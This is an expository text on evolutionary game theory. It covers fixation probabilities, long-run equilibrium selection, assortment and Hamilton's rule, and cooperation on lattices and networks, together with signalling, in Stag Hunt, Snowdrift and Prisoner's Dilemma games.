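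Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak (2007), in *The One-Third Law of Evolutionary Dynamics*, explain the one-third figure by following a neutral mutant's lineage until it dies out or takes over, counting only the steps at which its size changes. The expected number of such steps taken from a state with j mutants is 2(N − j)/N, which falls linearly from nearly 2 when mutants are rare to nearly 0 when they have almost taken over. Averaged with these weights, the share of mutants is ∫₀¹ 2x(1 − x)dx, or one third.

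Over a typical invasion attempt, both types therefore meet residents twice as often as invaders. Cooperators earn (R + 2S)/3 on average and defectors earn (T + 2P)/3, and weak selection favours whichever type earns more. The same law holds when whole generations reproduce at once and when individuals copy one another in pairs.

### Two tests for cooperation

A lone cooperator's takeover may be less likely than a neutral mutant's and still be more likely than a lone defector's. The table gives both chances as multiples of 1/N for three Stag Hunts, with N = 100 and w = 0.001:

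| R, S, T, P | Threshold x* | Lone cooperator takes over | Lone defector takes over | Ratio of the two chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 1, 3, 2 | 1/4 | 1.015 | 0.92 | 1.10 |
| 6, 0, 3, 2 | 2/5 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 1.05 |
| 4, 0, 3, 2 | 2/3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Selection favours the takeover of a population by a lone stag hunter only in the game with a threshold of 1/4. With a threshold of 2/5, it opposes takeover by a lone hunter of either type, but it opposes the hare hunter more strongly. In the running game, hare hunters do better than stag hunters once they exceed one third of the population. This is exactly the border of the one-third law, so a lone hare hunter is about as likely to take over as a neutral mutant.

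The ratio in the last column is the product of fᵢ/gᵢ over every number of cooperators i from 1 to N − 1. Each number counts once, so here the average opponent is equally likely to be a cooperator or a defector. Under weak selection in a large population, cooperation is more likely to replace defection than the reverse if R + S > T + P. This is also the condition for cooperation to be risk dominant, or equivalently for x* to be below one half.

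The right test depends on the question. Suppose mutants of both types appear equally often, but so rarely that each lineage dies out or takes over before the next one starts. The population is then nearly always uniform, and the ratio gives the relative time it spends in each state. In the game with a threshold of 2/5, the population spends slightly more than half its time hunting stag.

The results of the two tests differ more when selection is stronger. In a population of 10,000 playing that game with the same w, stag hunting is more than 140 times as likely to replace hare hunting as the reverse, but a lone stag hunter is only about a twentieth as likely to take over as a neutral mutant. According to Ohtsuki and colleagues, a threshold above one third rules out an advantage over a neutral mutant as long as w is small, however large N × w becomes. A threshold below one third guarantees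 that advantage only while selection is weak.

A population can therefore be too large, as well as too small, for selection to favour a lone stag hunter. With w = 0.001 and a threshold of 1/4, selection favours one in populations from 9 to about 6,500. The advantage peaks near 2,500, where the stag hunter is 19 per cent more likely to take over than a neutral mutant. In larger populations, too many stag hunters are needed to reach the threshold by chance. Taylor and colleagues give an example in which payoffs alone determine fitness, with R = 2.9, S = 1.8, T = 2.2 and P = 2. The threshold is 2/9, and selection favours a lone cooperator only in populations of 10 to 76.

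Another reason very small populations are bad for cooperators is that nobody plays against themselves, so a cooperator has one fewer cooperator among its possible partners than a defector does. In a population of one cooperator and one defector, the cooperator always gets S and the defector always gets T. Even in a harmony game with R = 3.1, S = 1.02, T = 3 and P = 1, Taylor and colleagues find that selection favours defectors in populations of up to 21. Only in populations of at least 102 do cooperators have the advantage whatever their share of the population.

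In the Prisoner's Dilemma, selection does not favour cooperators at any population size, but in a finite population their extinction is not certain. With the running example's payoffs, N = 100 and w = 0.001, a lone cooperator's chance of taking over is 0.93 times that of a neutral mutant.

### How long the Snowdrift mixture lasts

In a finite population, a long run of chance losses eventually eliminates one of the types in Snowdrift's stable mixture, and without mutation that type can't return.

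A finite population playing Snowdrift usually takes an extremely long time to lose one of the two strategies. In simulations and calculations by Roca and colleagues, this time grew exponentially with population size when individuals played many games between births. Their game had R = 1, S = 0.2, T = 1.8 and P = 0.01, which gives a mixed equilibrium with 19 per cent cooperators. The population stayed near that mixture for a very long time before losing its cooperators, unless it started very close to full cooperation.

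But defectors don't always win this way. In the running Snowdrift game, they are the smaller group and more likely to die out. If fitness equals payoff, their expected time to extinction grows roughly as e^(0.052N), so every additional hundred drivers multiplies it by about 180. The expected time for cooperators to die out grows much faster, roughly as e^(0.575N), so defectors die out first in any population large enough to be worth modelling.

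Even then, one new defector among cooperators earns 4 while they earn 3. In a large population, its lineage has about a one-in-four chance of escaping early extinction, so a little mutation is enough to restore the mixture, and the replicator equation remains a good guide. *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (Hauert and Miękisz, 2018) reports simulations with 10,000 individuals and w = 0.01 that matched the equation even when the predicted share of cooperators was close to 0 or 1.

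### Few games between births

Even in a large population, this agreement can fail if selection acts before payoffs average out. Roca and colleagues let a fixed number of random pairs play between births and reset all payoffs to zero after each birth. When only one pair plays, only its two members have earned anything, so one of them must reproduce. If they use the same strategy, that strategy reproduces whatever they earned, so R and P have no effect on selection. If one cooperates and the other defects, their chances of reproducing are in the ratio S to T.

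| Game | R, S, T, P | Many games between births | One game between births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | 1, 0.25, 0.75, 0.01 | Everyone cooperates | Everyone defects |
| Stag Hunt | 1, 0.01, 0.8, 0.2 | Threshold at 0.49 | Everyone defects |
| Snowdrift | 1, 0.2, 1.8, 0.01 | Long-lasting mixture at 0.19 | Everyone defects |

In the last column, a large population ends in defection from almost any starting point, and even in Snowdrift this takes a time roughly proportional to N. The Prisoner's Dilemma still ends in defection, as usual.

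In Harmony, about ten games between births were enough to recover the usual result, and this number didn't depend on population size. In the Stag Hunt, it took about a hundred, and with fewer games the threshold moved towards full cooperation.

Roca and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave everyone some fitness that didn't depend on the game, so these results don't arise only because individuals who haven't played can't reproduce. However, a very large amount of such fitness made evolution almost neutral.

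Hauert and Miękisz find a related effect in an infinite population. The replicator equation implicitly assumes that two individuals who compete to reproduce don't play each other. Suppose instead that each individual plays k partners, one of whom is its competitor. The mixed equilibrium then becomes

x* − (S − T) / [(k − 1)(R − S − T + P)].

With four partners, the stable share of cooperators in the running Snowdrift game falls from 2/3 to 4/9. In the running Stag Hunt, the threshold rises to 7/9 with ten partners and to 1 with four, which leaves stag hunting no basin of attraction. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperators die out faster. As in a population of two, this happens because a defector earns more than the cooperator it meets and is also that cooperator's rival.

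### Long-run selection by rare mutation

When mutations keep occurring, no uniform population is permanent. Sooner or later, enough hare hunters will switch to stag at once to push the group across the threshold, and the reverse will happen in a group of stag hunters. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Mailath, Kandori and Rob, 1993) analyzes where such a population spends its time when mutations are very rare.

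In their model, every player in a finite population earns the average payoff from playing everyone else. The better-paid strategy always gains, so luck enters only through mutation. The model's long-run outcome depends on how many mutations it takes to leave each basin of attraction. For ten hunters, the numbers are:

| R, S, T, P | Threshold x* | Mutations from all hare to stag's basin | Mutations from all stag to hare's basin | Long-run outcome |
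|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 1, 3, 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 7 | Stag |
| 6, 0, 3, 2 | 2/5 | 5 | 6 | Stag |
| 4, 0, 3, 2 | 2/3 | 8 | 3 | Hare |

Suppose that each hunter in the running game mutates with probability 0.01 per period, and that everyone then switches to the better-paid move before the next mutations. Three or more hunters mutate together about once in 8,800 periods, but eight or more do so about once in 200 trillion. The population therefore hunts hare almost all the time. As the mutation rate approaches zero, eight simultaneous mutations become ever rarer relative to three, and the share of time spent hunting hare approaches 1.

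In a large population, it takes about x*N mutations to leave the hare equilibrium and (1 − x*)N to leave the stag equilibrium, so the long run favours the risk-dominant strategy, which has the larger basin. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, reaches a similar conclusion for people who know only part of what others did in the past, choose the best reply to it and occasionally make mistakes. When mistakes are very rare, people typically play one equilibrium almost all the time. Young calls this equilibrium stochastically stable, and in games like the Stag Hunt it is again the risk-dominant one.

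The argument gives basin size a meaning that doesn't depend on where the population starts. It also assumes that mutations are equally likely in both equilibria, which is questionable because people who are doing badly might well experiment more. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) cites a proof by Bergin and Lipman that a suitable choice of mutation rates can select any stable state. In the running game with ten hunters, suppose that hare hunters experiment with probability 0.1 and stag hunters with probability 0.001. Eight hare hunters then experiment at the same time about three times as often as three stag hunters do, so the population spends most of its time hunting stag.

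### Waiting times and neighbours

A population may also take too long to reach its long-run outcome for that outcome to matter. With 100 hunters instead of ten, leaving the stag equilibrium in the running example takes 33 simultaneous mutations. At a mutation rate of 0.01, the expected wait is more than 10³⁹ periods. A population that starts out hunting stag will in practice continue to do so, even though hare is the long-run outcome. Ellison (1993) argues in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* that history largely determines how large populations play when everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else.

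When people interact with only a few neighbours, the wait can be short, and Ellison concludes that evolutionary forces may then determine the outcome. Suppose the 100 hunters form a ring, where each plays only the two hunters next to them and all choose the best reply to what those two did last. A stag hunter with one stag-hunting and one hare-hunting neighbour earns R + S = 4 in total and would earn T + P = 5 by hunting hare. Once two adjacent hunters have switched to hare, both do better by staying with it, and the stag hunters on either side do better by switching too. Two adjacent hunters somewhere in the ring mutate together about once in 100 periods, and hare hunting then takes only about 50 more periods to spread to everyone.

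The ring speeds up the spread of the risk-dominant strategy. In the games with thresholds of 1/4 and 2/5, R + S exceeds T + P, so two adjacent stag hunters are enough to convert a ring of hare hunters. *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion* describes a similar process for new technologies and practices, which become established in small, close-knit groups and spread from there. It reports that experiments on networks are consistent with this.

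### When luck in matching favours stag

Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996), in *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching*, change only how players meet. Each player has one random partner per period instead of playing everyone, and players then compare the average earnings of the two strategies in that period. In the long run, this change favours the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

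Suppose that 100 hunters all hunt hare in the running game, and two of them switch to stag and happen to meet. They earn 4 each while everyone else earns 2, so stag has the higher average. If everyone can switch at once, the whole population converts. Once everyone hunts stag, hare hunters can't earn more on average than stag hunters until there are at least 21 of them, even if every one of them is matched with a stag hunter. It therefore takes two mutations to reach the stag equilibrium and 21 to leave it. At a mutation rate of 0.01, the switch to stag takes only a few hundred periods.

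A single game per period helps stag hunters in Robson and Vega-Redondo's model, while a single game between births badly hurts them in the work of Roca and colleagues, because strategies spread differently in the two models. Roca and colleagues use the Moran process, in which an individual reproduces according to its own payoff, and a stag hunter who meets a hare hunter always does worse than that partner. Robson and Vega-Redondo's players compare whole strategies, so two stag hunters who happen to meet can make stag hunting look better to everyone at once.

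Miękisz's *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players* shows that the result depends on population size and on how many players can switch at once. With fewer than five hunters playing the running game, one hare hunter is enough to upset the stag equilibrium, and hare wins in the long run. More importantly, the result reverses in large populations if only one player can switch at a time and the mutation rate is low but fixed. A lucky meeting then converts at most one hunter to stag before the next round of matching. Because average earnings in a large population closely follow the shares of the two strategies, selection soon reduces the number of stag hunters again.

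Both conclusions are correct as limits. Stag wins if the mutation rate goes to zero in a large enough population of fixed size, and hare wins if the population grows while the mutation rate stays fixed. Predicting what an actual group will do therefore requires knowing its size, its mutation rate and how its members revise their choices, as well as the payoffs.

### Steady mutation in a very large population

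In a very large population, mutants appear all the time in predictable numbers, and their effect is to shift the equilibria. Let a fraction q of all offspring switch to the other strategy. The rate of change of x then gains an extra term,

q × [(1 − x) × defectors' payoff − x × cooperators' payoff],

which is the flow of new cooperators born to defectors minus the flow in the opposite direction. When the two payoffs are equal, this term pulls the population towards an even split. For the running games, the equilibrium shares of cooperators are:

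| Mutation rate q | Prisoner's Dilemma | Snowdrift | Stag Hunt: low outcome | Stag Hunt: threshold | Stag Hunt: high outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 66.7% | 0% | 66.7% | 100% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 65.4% | 1.0% | 68.2% | 95.8% |
| 3% | 3.3% | 63.5% | 3.2% | 75.0% | 83.5% |
| 10% | 12.9% | 59.0% | 12.7% | none | none |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutation keeps a few cooperators in the population, although selection removes them as fast as they appear. In Snowdrift, it shifts the mixture only slightly. The Stag Hunt is more sensitive. As the mutation rate rises, the share of stag hunters needed for cooperation to spread increases and the share at which cooperation settles falls, until the two meet at a rate of about 3.2 per cent. Above that rate, even a population that starts with only stag hunters ends up mostly hunting hare.

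Duong and Han (2021), in *Statistics of the number of equilibria in random social dilemma evolutionary games*, calculate how common this is when R = 1, P = 0 and the other two payoffs are random. With P = 0, a population of defectors has no offspring and therefore no mutants, so universal defection always remains an equilibrium. Their formulas imply that at a mutation rate of 10 per cent, 61 per cent of Stag Hunts still have three equilibria and 34 per cent have only universal defection.

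## Cooperators who meet each other more often

When players meet at random, a rare cooperator almost always faces a defector, so the payoff from mutual cooperation hardly matters. That payoff matters much more if cooperators tend to meet each other, as they may when relatives live side by side or players choose their partners.

### Adding assortment

Assortment, r, measures how much more likely a cooperator is than a defector to meet a cooperator. In *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Assortative Interactions*, Iyer and Killingback (2020) assume that each individual meets its own type with probability r and a random member of the population with probability 1 − r. If x is the share of cooperators, a cooperator's partner cooperates with probability r + (1 − r)x, and a defector's partner cooperates with probability (1 − r)x. The difference is r for any x.

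A cooperator now earns rR + (1 − r)[xR + (1 − x)S] on average, and a defector earns rP + (1 − r)[xT + (1 − x)P]. Subtracting the second from the first gives the cooperator's advantage:

r(R − P) + (1 − r)[x(R − T) + (1 − x)(S − P)].

The square bracket is the advantage under random meeting. Assortment multiplies it by 1 − r and adds r(R − P), where R − P is how much more a cooperator earns than a defector when each meets its own type. Assortment therefore moves a game in a straight line on the map of games, towards the point where both advantages equal R − P. That point lies in the Harmony quadrant, so with enough assortment any of the three games becomes a harmony game.

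Two critical values of r mark the crossings on the way. Setting x = 0 shows that rare cooperators invade a population of defectors when

r > (P − S)/(R − S).

Setting x = 1 shows that a population of cooperators resists rare defectors when

r > (T − R)/(T − P).

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the assortment r that cooperators need to invade defectors and the r they need to resist them both lie between 0 and 1. When r is between these two values, the outcome depends on which value is lower. If invading takes less assortment, each type can invade the other and they coexist, as in Snowdrift. If resisting takes less, the game behaves like a Stag Hunt.

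### The running games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma example, cooperators can invade when assortment r exceeds 1/3 and resist defectors when it exceeds 1/2. Between these values, each strategy can invade the other, as in Snowdrift. In the Stag Hunt, full cooperation is stable without any assortment, and stag hunters spread from any starting share once r exceeds 1/2. In Snowdrift, shovellers can always invade, and they resist defectors when r exceeds 1/4.

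| Assortment r | Prisoner's Dilemma: final share of cooperators | Snowdrift: final share of cooperators | Stag Hunt: threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 7/9 | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.92 | 1/2 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 0.4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A little assortment helps cooperators considerably in Snowdrift and the Stag Hunt but does not change the outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma. At r = 0.2, stag hunting's basin of attraction has grown from one third to one half, and only one driver in twelve still refuses to shovel in Snowdrift, but cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma still die out from every starting point. Between r = 1/3 and r = 1/2, however, small increases in r have a large effect on the Prisoner's Dilemma. At r = 0.4, the population settles at one third cooperators and the average payoff is 1.8, compared with 1 if everyone defects and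 3 if everyone cooperates.

More assortment helps cooperators in all three games because it replaces part of the bracket with R − P, which is at least as large as either of the old advantages. *Assortment and the evolution of cooperation in a Moran process* reports a similar result in its abstract for finite populations, where greater assortment increases the odds that the number of cooperators will rise rather than fall in all three games, whatever their current number.

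More assortment does not always leave a population better off. *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2026) argues that it can stabilise inefficient outcomes that were out of reach before. The clearest example is just outside the three games, where a pair earns the most in total when one player cooperates and the other defects. With R = 1, S = 2, T = 3 and P = 0, random meeting leads to an even mixture of cooperators and defectors, in which everyone earns 1.5 on average. If r is above 2/3, everyone cooperates and earns only 1.

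### Hamilton's rule

With additive payoffs, where cooperating costs c and gives the partner b, R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. Both critical values then equal c/b. The cooperator's advantage is rb − c at every share of cooperators, so they take over if

r > c/b

and die out if r is smaller. This is Hamilton's rule, which the biologist William Hamilton derived in 1964 for altruism between relatives, with r as their genetic relatedness. As Ale, Brown and Sullivan (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation*, point out, the derivation needs only that like meets like, and kinship is one way of bringing that about.

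With other payoffs, a single ratio no longer determines both whether full cooperation is stable and whether cooperators can invade. Ale and colleagues find that Hamilton's rule still gives the condition for full cooperation to be stable in Snowdrift, but their b is the benefit to both drivers together. In the notation of the running game, where each driver gains b, the condition is r > c/(2b), or 1/4. The rule doesn't determine whether shovellers can invade, since they can invade even at r = 0.

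Snowdrift becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma when c exceeds b. Taylor and Day (2004) call this case the blizzard game in *Cooperate with thy neighbour?* and note that it could have a stable mix of cooperators and defectors if cooperators met each other more often. With b = 4 and c = 5, that happens when r is between 0.4 and 0.625.

*Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* (Iyer and Killingback, 2016) illustrates the Stag Hunt with two people in a rowing boat. Reaching the shore is worth b/2 to each, and reaching it in time for a party is worth another 3b/2, but they make the party only if both row. Rowing costs c. The formula for invasion gives r > (2c − b)/(3b) as the condition for rowers to invade a population of idlers. If c = b, r must exceed 1/3.

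These rules take r as given, but the tendency to meet one's own type can also evolve. *Assortativity evolving from social dilemmas* finds that when it evolves along with cooperation, only complete assortment or none is stable in the long run, and the payoffs determine which is more stable. Repeated play also creates assortment, because players can then cooperate mainly with those who cooperate back.

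### Clusters on a lattice

The simplest source of assortment is players staying in one place. If offspring settle next to their parents, or people copy their neighbours, players with the same strategy end up side by side. In 1992, Martin Nowak and Robert May showed how much this can matter in the Prisoner's Dilemma by placing players on a square lattice, where each played its neighbours and then copied whoever nearby had earned the most. Roca and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight neighbours per player, R = 1, S = 0, T between 1 and 2, and P close to 0, at the edge of the Prisoner's Dilemma region. Cooperators survived over much of that range of T, although they would have died out if players had met at random.

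The payoffs at the edge of a cluster explain why. Suppose P is 0 and a straight line separates a block of cooperators from a block of defectors. A cooperator on the line has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5, while a defector on the line has three and earns 3T. One row further back, cooperators have eight cooperating neighbours and earn 8, more than any defector on the line can earn. Cooperators at the edge therefore never switch, because they always have a more successful cooperator behind them. Defectors at the edge switch if 5 is greater than 3T, so the cooperators advance whenever T is below 5/3.

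This protection depends heavily on the cluster's shape and on the copying rule. On Hauert's tutorial website, EvoLudo, players copy neighbours with higher payoffs, with a probability that increases with the difference. A straight stripe of cooperators expands at first, but unevenly, and defectors can invade once its boundary becomes ragged. The stripe breaks up into small compact clusters that drift and sometimes divide or die out.

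Even when cooperators form compact clusters, cooperation survives only if its cost is small relative to its benefit. *Spatial effects in social dilemmas* (Hauert, 2006) gives the rule of thumb that, for pairs of players, the net benefit of mutual cooperation must be more than ten times the cost. With additive payoffs, b must exceed about 11c. Few of the Prisoner's Dilemmas on the map meet that condition.

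### Why space can hurt cooperation in Snowdrift

In Snowdrift, cooperators survive even when players meet at random, and Hauert and Doebeli found in 2004 that a lattice often leaves fewer of them. They used payoffs R = 1, S = 2 − T and P = 0, again with T between 1 and 2. As Roca and colleagues report, the lattice increased cooperation a little when T was low and reduced it at medium and high values. When T was high enough, cooperators disappeared.

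In Snowdrift, the best reply is to do the opposite of one's neighbours, so a cooperator deep inside a cluster would do better by defecting, while a lone cooperator among defectors does well. On EvoLudo, a stripe of cooperators first sends branches into the defectors' territory, and the defectors then eat into the stripe until only a skeleton is left. The clusters are thin filaments, and Taylor and Day point out that their members are exposed to exploitation and may be worse off than if they had been matched with partners at random.

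This is consistent with the formula, in which assortment always raises cooperation in Snowdrift, because a lattice doesn't necessarily produce assortment. Cooperators in thin filaments can have fewer cooperating neighbours than they would if they met others at random, which amounts to a negative r. In the running Snowdrift example, r = −0.1 lowers the stable share of cooperators from 0.67 to 0.58.

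Hauert checked this by counting who met whom. In his simulations, individuals on a lattice interacted in groups of five, and he compared three Snowdrift-like games that would each give equal shares of cooperators and defectors under random meeting. The games differed in how much each additional cooperator contributed to the group:

| Value of each additional cooperator | Share of cooperators on the lattice | Who met whom |
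|---|---|---|
| Nothing after the first | About one third | Like met like less often than at random |
| Half as much as the one before | About one half | Like met like more often than at random |
| 80 per cent as much as the one before | Most of the population | Like met like more often than at random |

The first game fits the formula with a negative r, and the last fits it with a positive one. The middle game does not fit, because cooperators met each other more often than at random but gained nothing from it. Local competition probably cancelled the benefit. The replicator equation assumes that individuals compete with the whole population for places in the next generation. On a lattice they compete with their neighbours, so a cooperator helps the neighbours who may replace it, and a successful cluster's offspring mostly displace each other. Taylor and Day note that biologists had long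 known of this effect. The formula is therefore correct about how often cooperators meet, but it needs a correction when competition is also local.

### Copying rules and networks

Roca and colleagues noticed that the studies behind the contrast between the two games had also used different copying rules. Nowak and May's players always copied the best neighbour. Hauert and Doebeli's used a version of the replicator rule, under which a player compares itself with a neighbour and may copy only one that earns more, with a probability proportional to the difference in earnings. When Roca and colleagues ran both games under both rules, the contrast between the games mostly disappeared. In each game the lattice helped cooperators at low T and hurt them, or failed to help, at high T. The crossover depended on the copying rule, coming at about T = 1.7 when players copied the best neighbour and at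 about 1.15 under the replicator rule.

The Snowdrift game in the running example belongs to the same family, since dividing its payoffs by 3 gives R = 1, S = 2/3, T = 4/3 and P = 0. At this value of T, a lattice with eight neighbours per player should lower the share of cooperators under the replicator rule and raise it if everyone copies their highest-scoring neighbour. Whether the lattice helps cooperation in this game therefore depends on the update rule as well as the payoffs.

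EvoLudo describes Hauert and Doebeli's result as very robust because it holds across different lattice geometries and whether players update together or one at a time. Roca and colleagues also found that update timing seldom matters. But the result is sensitive to the copying rule, which varying the geometry or timing does not test.

To see which features of a network matter, Roca and colleagues simulated populations of 10,000 across the whole map of games. When every player had four neighbours, a square lattice gave almost the same results as a random network. With six or eight neighbours, the lattice had much larger effects than the random network. This is because two of a player's neighbours are often neighbours of each other on the denser lattices, forming a triangle, but rarely are in a large random network.

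Triangles preserve the dense patches of cooperators that happen to exist at the start, but whether those patches grow depends on the game. If the population as a whole is at the mixed equilibrium, a dense patch has a higher share of cooperators than the equilibrium does. In the Stag Hunt, this puts the patch above the threshold for cooperation to spread, so nearby defectors convert and the patch grows. In Snowdrift, the same patch has too many cooperators, so some of them switch to defection.

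Cooperation increases most consistently in the Stag Hunt when cooperators meet each other more often. Roca and colleagues give an example with R = 1, S = −0.65, T = 0.65 and P = 0. The threshold is a cooperator share of 0.65, so a well-mixed population that started with half cooperators would end up all defecting. On the lattice with eight neighbours, isolated cooperators soon disappeared, but the denser patches grew until they filled the population. When players copied their most successful neighbour, cooperation could spread even from a starting share of one third, because one small patch with a straight edge is enough and a large population almost always contains one. Under the replicator rule, the outcome still depended on the starting share.

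Snowdrift benefits more from inequality in the number of neighbours. In a scale-free network, most players have few neighbours and a few hubs have very many. A hub earns a lot whether it cooperates or defects, so its neighbours copy it. Its earnings then fall if it has defected and rise further if it has cooperated, so hubs tend to settle on cooperation and their neighbours follow. This works when cooperating against a defector still gives a payoff above zero, which is true in Snowdrift but not in most of the Stag Hunt and Prisoner's Dilemma quadrants. In those quadrants the effect was weaker and depended more on the copying rule.

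When players chose the best reply to their neighbours' current moves instead of copying anyone, results on networks were much like those under random meeting. The exception was the Stag Hunt on lattices, where structure helped stag hunters if they started as less than half of the population and hurt them if they started as more than half. Roca and colleagues conclude that population structure has no general effect on cooperation, and their simulations support this well. The claim that space promotes cooperation is best supported for the Stag Hunt, which researchers had studied least.

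### A corrected payoff matrix

Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, derived a formula for weak selection on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, k, with k at least 3. This is the ordinary replicator equation with two payoffs changed. A cooperator facing a defector gets S + Δ instead of S, and a defector facing a cooperator gets T − Δ instead of T.

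The size of Δ depends on how individuals replace each other. Under death-birth updating, a random individual dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place in proportion to their fitness. Then

Δ = [(k + 1)(R − P) + S − T] / [(k + 1)(k − 2)].

Birth-death updating is the Moran process, except that the offspring replaces a random neighbour of its parent. Then

Δ = (R + S − T − P) / (k − 2).

A third rule, imitation, is like death-birth updating except that the individual survives and its own strategy also competes. Under each rule, Δ adds the same amount to both of the cooperator's advantages, so the network moves the game diagonally on the map. As k grows, Δ approaches zero and the equation approaches its usual form.

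Ohtsuki and Nowak apply this to a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 5, S = 0, T = 8 and P = 1. With three neighbours and death-birth updating, Δ = (4 × 4 − 8)/4 = 2, so S rises to 2 and T falls to 6. Cooperators now have an advantage of +1 when rare and −1 when common, so the game becomes a Snowdrift with a stable mixture at one half. With R = 15, S = 0, T = 16 and P = 8, the same network produces a Stag Hunt with a threshold of 5/7.

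The derivation also shows how much assortment such a network creates. Under weak selection, neighbours share a strategy as often as if r were 1/(k − 1), under all three rules. In the example that makes r equal to 1/2, and by the earlier formulas 3/7 would be enough to remove defectors. On the network they keep half the population, and local competition accounts for the difference. The table makes the same comparison for the running games with k = 4, where r is 1/3:

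| | Prisoner's Dilemma: final share of cooperators | Snowdrift: final share of cooperators | Stag Hunt: threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random meeting | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Assortment of 1/3, competition with everyone | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Network, death-birth | 0 | 1 | 0.43 |
| Network, imitation | 0 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Network, birth-death | 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

For additive payoffs, assortment of 1/(k − 1) would let cooperators win if b/c were above k − 1. On the network, b/c must be above k under death-birth updating and above k + 2 under imitation, and cooperators never win under birth-death updating. Hauert attributes the difference between birth-death and death-birth updating to whether competing cooperators and defectors are neighbours. In a birth-death process they are, so the cooperator has just helped its rival. In a death-birth process they compete for the empty place between them and are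 usually not neighbours.

Birth-death updating even raises the threshold in the running Stag Hunt example. The rule's Δ is positive only if R + S is greater than T + P, which is the condition for cooperation to be risk dominant, so it enlarges whichever basin was already larger. Hauert's simulations seem to conflict with this, since space enlarged the cooperators' basin under all three rules he tried. But he simulated strong selection on a lattice with many triangles, whereas *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* (2018) describes the Ohtsuki–Nowak equation as a very good approximation for infinitely large regular networks with almost no triangles. The simulations of Roca and colleagues suggest that both differences matter, because triangles helped stag hunters most and the effect of a network faded as selection weakened.

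The equation also predicts more cooperation in Snowdrift than Hauert and Doebeli found. A network always raises the share of cooperators under death-birth updating and imitation, but under birth-death updating it does so only if b/c is above 3/2. If the cost of clearing the road rises from 2 to 3, b/c falls to 4/3, and under that rule a network where each player has four neighbours lowers the share from 0.40 to 0.30. Ohtsuki and Nowak consider this qualitatively consistent with the 2004 finding, because one of Hauert and Doebeli's copying rules is equivalent to birth-death updating when selection is weak.

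### Secret handshakes

Players who can't choose where they live may still recognise each other. The economist Arthur Robson proposed in 1990 that cooperators could do this with a signal that has no meaning of its own. Suppose everyone hunts hare, and a mutant appears that makes a gesture nobody else makes. It hunts stag with anyone who returns the gesture and hare with everyone else.

In the running Stag Hunt example, this mutant earns 2 against ordinary hare hunters and 4 against its own kind. If a share y of the population uses the handshake, its users earn 2 + 2y on average and the others earn 2, so the handshake spreads from any starting share. There is no threshold because its users never hunt stag alone. Meetings are still random, but cooperators cooperate only with each other, as they would under complete assortment.

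In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the handshake spreads among defectors in the same way, with its users earning 1 + 2y against the defectors' 1. But a second mutant that gives the handshake and then defects earns 5 against each honest user, while honest users earn 3 against each other, so fakers take over and the handshake no longer identifies cooperators. In the Stag Hunt, a faker earns 3 against an honest user, less than the 4 that honest users earn against each other, so fakers can't invade once the handshake is common. They can invade in Snowdrift, where a driver who gives the handshake and then stays in the car earns 4 against an honest user, while honest users earn 3 against each other.

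The handshake can therefore permanently establish cooperation in a Stag Hunt, but in Snowdrift and the Prisoner's Dilemma it gives cooperators only a temporary advantage. That advantage could last if new signals appeared as fast as defectors learned to copy the old ones.

### Costly signals in all three games

Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour (2026), in *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, simulated this kind of race. Each of their 1,800 individuals could send any of 100 signals, which had fixed costs of up to 0.5 and no built-in meaning. Individuals inherited a probability of sending each signal and a rule for whether to cooperate with a partner who sent it, and both could mutate. Each individual met one random partner per generation, and those with higher payoffs, net of signal costs, had more offspring.

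In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as the running game, cooperation survived, but defection remained more common. The most common outcome was that one player cooperated and the other defected. When a signal brought cooperation, it spread, attracted exploiters and lost its effect, and other signals replaced it. A signal that greatly reduced its sender's payoff could still become common if it brought in enough cooperation to make up for the loss, so a signal's net return predicted its frequency better than the size of that loss did. In the Stag Hunt, nearly everyone came to cooperate, and the population settled on a narrow range of signals that reduced the sender's payoff only slightly.

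The Prisoner's Dilemma result is the most informative of the three, because cooperators would otherwise survive only through mutation. In the Snowdrift game, with R = 3, S = 1, T = 5 and P = 0, one third of the population would cooperate even without signals, so partial cooperation is expected. In the Stag Hunt, with R = 5, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1, stag hunting spreads without signals once more than one third of the population hunts stag. Stag is therefore already risk dominant, and a harder test would use a game in which it is not.

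Abolhasani and colleagues then put 1,600 individuals on a lattice with four neighbours each, and cooperation rose substantially in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift. They point out that spatial structure often reduces cooperation in Snowdrift, and suggest that it rose here because neighbours come to share conventions about which signals deserve cooperation. That is plausible, but the rule for replacing individuals may also have contributed. Each place goes to an offspring of its occupant or of a neighbour, with fitter parents more likely to win it, which is close to Ohtsuki and Nowak's imitation rule. Under weak selection, that rule alone would raise the share of cooperators in this Snowdrift game from 0.33 to about 0.55. Selection in the simulations was strong, so the figure is only a rough guide.

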